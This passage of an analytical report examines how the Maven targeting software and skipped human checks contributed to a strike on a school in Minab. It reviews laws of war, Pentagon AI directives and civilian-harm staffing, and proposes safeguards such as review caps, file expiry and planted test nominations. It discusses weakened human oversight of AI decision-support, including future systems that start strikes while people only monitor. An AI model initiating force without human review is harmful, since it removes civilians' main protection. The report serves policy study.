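Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

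In the Minab case, Central Command staff appear to have left the cross-checking to the software, a problem Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned about. This differs from an officer clicking "accept" because the machine is usually right. The staff may have trusted Maven to do a job it had never done, and even a perfect record on its actual tasks would have given them no reason to rely on it for that job.

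Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work says the function has already caught some anomalies. Palantir could therefore have built such a check earlier, and it might have taken the staff very little time to use. Whether it would have flagged the school depends on which records it could search.

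### An old error in a faster process

One explanation for Minab is that fast processing let an old database error lead to a missile launch. The error had been there for about a decade and was harmless as long as nobody planned to attack Iran. Once Maven could turn a large database into a ranked list within minutes, staff could put forward many old entries at once, along with any errors they contained.

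Whether speed explains the error depends on what staff used to do in the hours that the software saved. If they looked at recent images of each site while compiling the target list, somebody might have noticed the football pitch. Copying coordinates and arguing over which base mattered most would not have exposed the error. According to the Los Angeles Times, the work included assessing how each target served the aims of the operation, which a person could do for a "naval facility" without looking at a new image of it.

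Faster software could also have prevented the strike. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. The note stayed there for more than six years and never reached the people who needed it. Maven is best at moving information between disconnected systems, so the failure was partly due to too little automation.

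### The checks that nobody made

There is stronger evidence that people skipped a check. The New Arab relays a July CNN report in which three sources said the military had ignored repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Analysts could not update all the information before the attack began, and the sources said the decision to go ahead contributed directly to the strike on the school.

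This is hard to reconcile with the account that staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old information. If the platform did warn them, they were right to expect a warning, and someone chose to bypass it. The accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if one group dismissed them while another trusted the list it received. A log of who saw an alert on the Minab file and what they did about it would settle the question.

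Specialists in civilian harm did not review the site either. Such reviews were not required but had become routine, and Central Command had cut the team responsible for them from ten people to one. The officials don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

A basic check would have been feasible. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target file with a recent satellite image, a public map and a web search. Fifty analysts could then check 1,000 targets in ten hours. If only a quarter of the files were old enough to raise doubts, they could check those in two and a half hours. Some targets would need much longer, but the school was not a difficult case because it had a website and a painted playground.

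Without delaying the attack, the planners could have left out any building with an outdated file until someone had checked it. At Minab, they would have left out one building beside a base where they hit at least six others. The best argument for skipping the check is surprise, because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A delay of several days might have allowed Iran to disperse its missiles and use them against American troops, but leaving out those buildings did not require a delay. The United States also chose when the war began, so by Human Rights Watch's argument it could not claim that it lacked time.

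### Whether a slower process would have failed too

Militaries made this kind of mistake long before AI. The planners who misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade worked without Maven, and the United States had about ten years of peacetime to correct the entry for Minab. A slower process would have started with the same wrong classification and unconnected note from 2019. In March, Semafor's sources similarly blamed people rather than AI.

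That is a good argument against blaming the software for creating the error, but a slower process would have had more chances to catch it. Analysts would have had longer to deal with the warnings about old intelligence, and the civilian-harm specialists might have reviewed the site. Staff cuts removed some of these chances, and would have weakened a slow process too.

A slower campaign might also have saved the children by accident. The school was emptying when the missiles hit. If it had been lower on the list and American forces had struck it a few days later, the decision would have been just as bad, but hardly anyone would have been inside. The death toll on the first morning of the war therefore reflects how many buildings the Americans attacked at once, as well as how badly they checked them.

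On the available evidence, an old error most likely got through because people skipped checks that could have caught it. Pressure to prepare a very large target list within days gave them a reason to skip those checks, and false confidence in Maven probably made skipping them seem less risky. Speed did not cause the original error. However, these conclusions rest largely on accounts from anonymous officials, and people close to a disaster have reasons to blame the software, the deadline or each other. The Pentagon's report could change this assessment if it shows that an analyst re-examined the site and still took it for part of the base.

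### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports the witnesses' central warning that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

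According to published accounts, the target in Minab went through several stages of human assessment, which formally met the requirement for a person to decide. But that requirement did not make anyone look at a current image of the building. A rule that requires approval can't protect civilians unless it also requires someone to verify the facts behind the target and gives them time to do it.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the hearing's witnesses as Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no serving official, so nobody who had taken part in the targeting gave evidence. The hearing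 took place a day before the UN mission published its findings and several days before Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon investigation.

Cooper has said several times that humans make the final decision on what to strike, as Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* also reports. That doesn't answer the witnesses, who complained about the quality of human approval rather than its absence. When Senator Mark Kelly asked about civilian casualties and Minab, Cooper replied that an investigation was under way, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Kelly's office.

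A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". That may be true of US intentions at Minab, but the UN mission's finding was about verification. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, and its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the command regularly brings experts together for this purpose.

### Accuracy across the whole campaign

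On 2 March, Hegseth called the campaign the "most lethal and precise" in history and said there would be "no stupid rules of engagement". He gave no figure for precision, which usually means how close a weapon lands to its aim point. By that measure, the missiles at Minab may have been very precise. Central Command declined to give The Intercept an estimate of civilian deaths.

Other organisations have counted deaths, but not wrong decisions. By 11 March the Iranian Red Crescent Society had reported more than 1,300 civilians killed. Asia Times cites a count by the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency of more than 1,200 civilians, including nearly 200 children, with hundreds more deaths under review. Iran's internet blackout made verification difficult. Both counts combine deaths from American and Israeli strikes, so dividing them by the number of American targets would give a meaningless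 rate.

The Minab error could have happened even with a very low error rate. If Minab had been the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, 99.9 percent of the American military's identifications would have been correct. That one error killed more than 150 people. At the same rate, a campaign of 11,000 targets would include 11 wrong targets. Some of those strikes would hit empty buildings, so two campaigns with identical accuracy could have very different death tolls.

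To measure accuracy usefully, investigators would start with a random sample of the targets struck, including those that produced no reports of civilian harm. They would establish what each target was and compare that with its file on the day of the strike. They would also need to separate targets already on file before the war from those found during it, and record how long people had spent on each. Otherwise, a low error rate for well-studied missile bases could hide a high one for vehicles approved in a few minutes.

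The military could start with an easier test, using Palantir's new function, which checks whether a target's file is out of date or contradicts other intelligence. Running it on the files of targets that American forces have already struck would show how many contained warnings like those at Minab. The test would miss errors that left no trace in the records, but it would give the first estimate of how many of the campaign's targets were struck based on information that somebody had reason to doubt.

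## Rules and staffing that decide how saved time is used

Commanders can use the time that software saves to carry out checks or to work through more targets. The law of war, standing orders and the size of the headquarters staff limit this choice.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

The main treaty rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but the duty to take feasible precautions is also part of customary law, which binds all states.

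Many governments define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. This definition allows a crew under fire to do less checking than a staff planning a raid for the following week.

Suppose software cuts the time an analyst needs to compare a target file with recent satellite images from a day to ten minutes. It is disputed whether the analyst must now make the comparison every time. The word "everything" suggests so. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes prosecutor in The Hague wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. But a commander can reply that the ten minutes are needed to deal with a rocket launcher that is shelling friendly troops, and that the law does not require every conceivable check.

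The commander's reply is convincing for the launcher but much less convincing for a bunker that hasn't moved in ten years. It is weakest when the ten minutes would be used to nominate another empty barracks, because the commander chose that extra work. The duty to check also depends on how much doubt remains. If three sources already show a tank firing, a fourth adds little. So the law probably doesn't require staff to use all the saved time for checking, but they have less excuse under it for skipping a quick check that could settle a real doubt.

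Because Article 57 covers people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, it arguably applies to officers who set the schedule. An approving officer may have done everything possible in the two minutes allowed per file, while the planner who set that limit did not.

### Proportionality and the commander's own judgement

The proportionality rule sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage, and it leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, which they must use in good faith. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI decision-support systems could erode that judgement.

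She argues that armed forces had already turned parts of the judgement into numbers before AI, such as casualty estimates and cut-off values. A cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior officer. It doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, but officers may start to treat it as a permitted number of deaths. Suppose the cut-off is five and software estimates that a strike on a supply truck would kill four civilians. An officer in a hurry may approve the strike because four is below five, without asking whether destroying one truck justifies four deaths.

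AI can produce such numbers faster and at more stages of targeting, so commanders may do less of the reasoning themselves. Dorsey warns that their decisions could then seem justified by the algorithm but still break the law, and that this could lead to more civilian harm when decisions are made quickly and in large numbers.

Others argue that software lets a commander weigh more information. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, accept that careful use could help armed forces comply with the law, for example by gathering online information about where civilians are or recommending the weapon least likely to harm them. Dorsey also concedes that such tools can help protect civilians. But Zhou and Greipl think AI is better suited to tasks with a clear mathematical goal, such as placing forces, than to the judgements the law requires. They also point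 out that AI cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy and would only apply it faster.

What the screen shows strongly affects how carefully a commander considers a strike. A note that a clinic 200 metres away is busy in the evenings might lead the commander to strike at night instead, while a green label marked "acceptable" encourages them to stop thinking. As a safeguard, commanders could be required to write down what the strike would achieve and why that justifies the expected harm before they see any overall rating. This would take a few minutes per strike, though under pressure officers might paste in the same sentence every time.

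Evidence that relying on AI erodes judgement comes mostly from outside the military. In a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, doctors who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and spotting a growth is a different task from weighing lives against military advantage.

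### American rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including functions such as pointing out and prioritising targets when those functions are part of a weapon. It does not clearly cover a separate program like the Maven Smart System, which ranks targets and sends approved orders to another unit's missile battery.

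The boundary between decision-support software and autonomous weapons may depend on how engineers connect the equipment. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that link decision-support software directly to fire-control systems, so that the software can point a weapon at a target for the user. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Even where the directive applies, it does not specify how long "appropriate" judgement should take.

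President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed on 5 June 2026. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which fell on 3 September, and annual reviews after that. An update could extend the directive to stand-alone targeting software, but the memorandum's main aim is faster adoption. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, so a supplier would struggle to insist on a minimum human review. That requirement would have to come from the military's own orders or from Congress.

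The Pentagon's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 also pushes for speed, calling for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". But one of its orders, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, could improve checking. It requires every part of the department to list its data and the ways to access it, at all levels of classification. If staff follow this order, a note like the one an analyst wrote about the Minab school in 2019 is less likely to sit unread in a separate system.

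The military also revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the revised doctrine predicts that AI will speed up operations, warns against over-reliance on its output, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

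The new doctrine also describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. At present, a person starts it. The change would affect what happens when reviewers run out of time. Suppose 500 nominations arrive and staff can review only 100. The other 400 strikes don't happen if a person has to start each one, but they could go ahead unreviewed if AI starts them and a person has to stop the bad ones. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

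### The people who do the checking

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm put specialists in its commands. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one before the strike on Minab. If a specialist needs half an hour to check a file, ten could check 1,000 files in just over six working days, while one would need about three months. Software that prepares those files in minutes doesn't shorten the specialist's check and may increase the number of files to check.

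The Pentagon also has too few people overseeing its use of AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled by February, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. These staff help others follow the department's AI guidelines and do not check targets.

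The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody can find out whether faster software has changed the error rate. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation to address the shortage of staff.

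### What the Red Cross, NATO, Britain and the UN have asked for

Zhou and Greipl come closest to addressing review time directly. They want users to have enough time to question the software's output and a separate source of data to check it against. They also recommend legal reviews of all decision-support systems that contribute to decisions to use force, limits on the software's tasks, and particular caution with tools that predict how dangerous a person is. They don't say how much time is enough, and the right amount would differ between striking a bunker and intercepting an incoming missile.

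The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It adds that a ship's defences may have to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than a person can react. That is a good reason for automatic air defence, but it doesn't apply to a building on a target list. NATO's principles for responsible AI include lawfulness and accountability, but the numerical goals of its Next Generation Targeting project concern only volume and speed.

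UN talks on weapons have concentrated on autonomous weapons since 2013. A draft definition from November 2024 covers systems that can engage a target without human intervention, which leaves out software that only recommends targets. Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision-support systems to those talks, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. Separate talks could address how people use the software, but governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on a treaty.

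### Measures that protect review time

A cap on nominations per reviewer preserves the time for each review even when a headquarters cuts staff. If each reviewer may take 16 nominations in an eight-hour shift, ten reviewers can handle 160 a day at half an hour each, and five can handle only 80. When nominations exceed that capacity, the headquarters must either leave some lawful targets alone or pay for more reviewers. No good public evidence exists on such caps in targeting, but American medical laboratories have used one for decades. Under federal rules, a technician may examine at most 100 cervical smear slides a day by eye, over no less than eight hours, which allows at least 4.8 minutes per slide on average. The rule followed reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers. It is a useful precedent, but it doesn't show what the limit should be for targeting.

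A minimum review time would rule out the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described in Gaza. It would also waste time on easy cases and let some urgent targets escape, and a reviewer could let the time pass without checking the target. Even careful use of the time doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since the staff in Kabul watched a car for eight hours and still misjudged it. Requiring reviewers to take certain actions, such as opening a recent image and reading the original intelligence, would probably work better. Commanders could waive the minimum time for urgent targets if the system recorded each waiver and the reason.

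A second reviewer can help a lot if that person makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of wrong nominations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. But if half of what the first reviewer misses comes from a misleading file that would fool anyone, 12 percent get past both. A second reviewer at Minab who used the same database would have read the same wrong label. The second reviewer therefore needs different sources and should reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could do part of this check by comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

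Target files could have an expiry date, after which the software would refuse to put them on a strike list until a named officer overrides the block. A warning that staff can dismiss is not enough, because the military reportedly ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab. If a database holds 20,000 targets and an analyst needs half an hour to verify each one, checking them all once a year takes 10,000 hours, or five to six full-time analysts. During a war, clouds or a shortage of satellites could delay the checks and leave sound targets blocked for days.

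Headquarters could also slip false nominations into the queue and measure how many of them reviewers catch. Airports test screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. There is good evidence that people need the practice. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Wrong nominations also become rarer as software improves, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

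Planting 20 false nominations among 1,000 to test reviewers would take up about 2 percent of review time. If reviewers caught 16 of the 20, their true catch rate could be between about 60 and 95 percent, so a headquarters would need to combine several days of tests for a more precise estimate. The best test cases would be real past mistakes, since reviewers may learn to recognise invented ones. The system must also make it impossible to launch a strike based on a false nomination, which is a serious danger if the location shown is real.

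Logs of rejections are much easier to keep because the software can record them automatically, and they would also help investigators in Gaza. They set an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers could be catching. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 percent of nominations, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. But a commander who turned the rejection rate into a quota would encourage reviewers to reject sound targets. Armed forces may also resist keeping logs that investigators could later use against them.

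Publishing error rates beside target counts would give commanders a reason to care about both. But estimating the error rate from a random sample of strikes is slow and may be impossible in enemy territory. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If investigators found no wrong targets among 100 strikes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 330 wrong targets in a campaign of 11,000.

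### What the measures would cost together

Suppose a headquarters has 50 staff and handles 200 nominations a day, each taking two staff hours. Software cuts this to one hour, including a 30-minute review, saving 200 staff hours a day. The table uses invented figures to show one way to use those hours.

| Use of the saved time | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|
| Extend each review from 30 to 45 minutes | 50 |
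| Add a 15-minute independent check of each nomination | 50 |
| Update 50 old files, at 30 minutes each | 25 |
| Review four false nominations, at one hour each | 4 |
| Investigate two past strikes, at 20 hours each | 40 |
| Total | 169 |

The headquarters could do all of this in the saved time and still have 31 hours left. If it doubled its nominations to 400 or cut its staff to 25, it would have no saved hours for any of it.

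Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that faster processes rarely help much unless decision roles and oversight also change, and the same is true of these measures. A cap or an expiry date won't protect anyone if the officer who can waive it is judged by the number of targets struck. A headquarters could give a lawyer or a civilian-harm specialist the power to put a file on hold, and allow only a senior commander to overrule them, in writing. This would cause some delays, and an overcautious specialist could let real threats escape.

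Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the major commands. They want these teams to help develop and deploy the software, but the teams could also run the tests with false nominations and track error rates. The teams would need to report to someone other than the officers whose work they measure.
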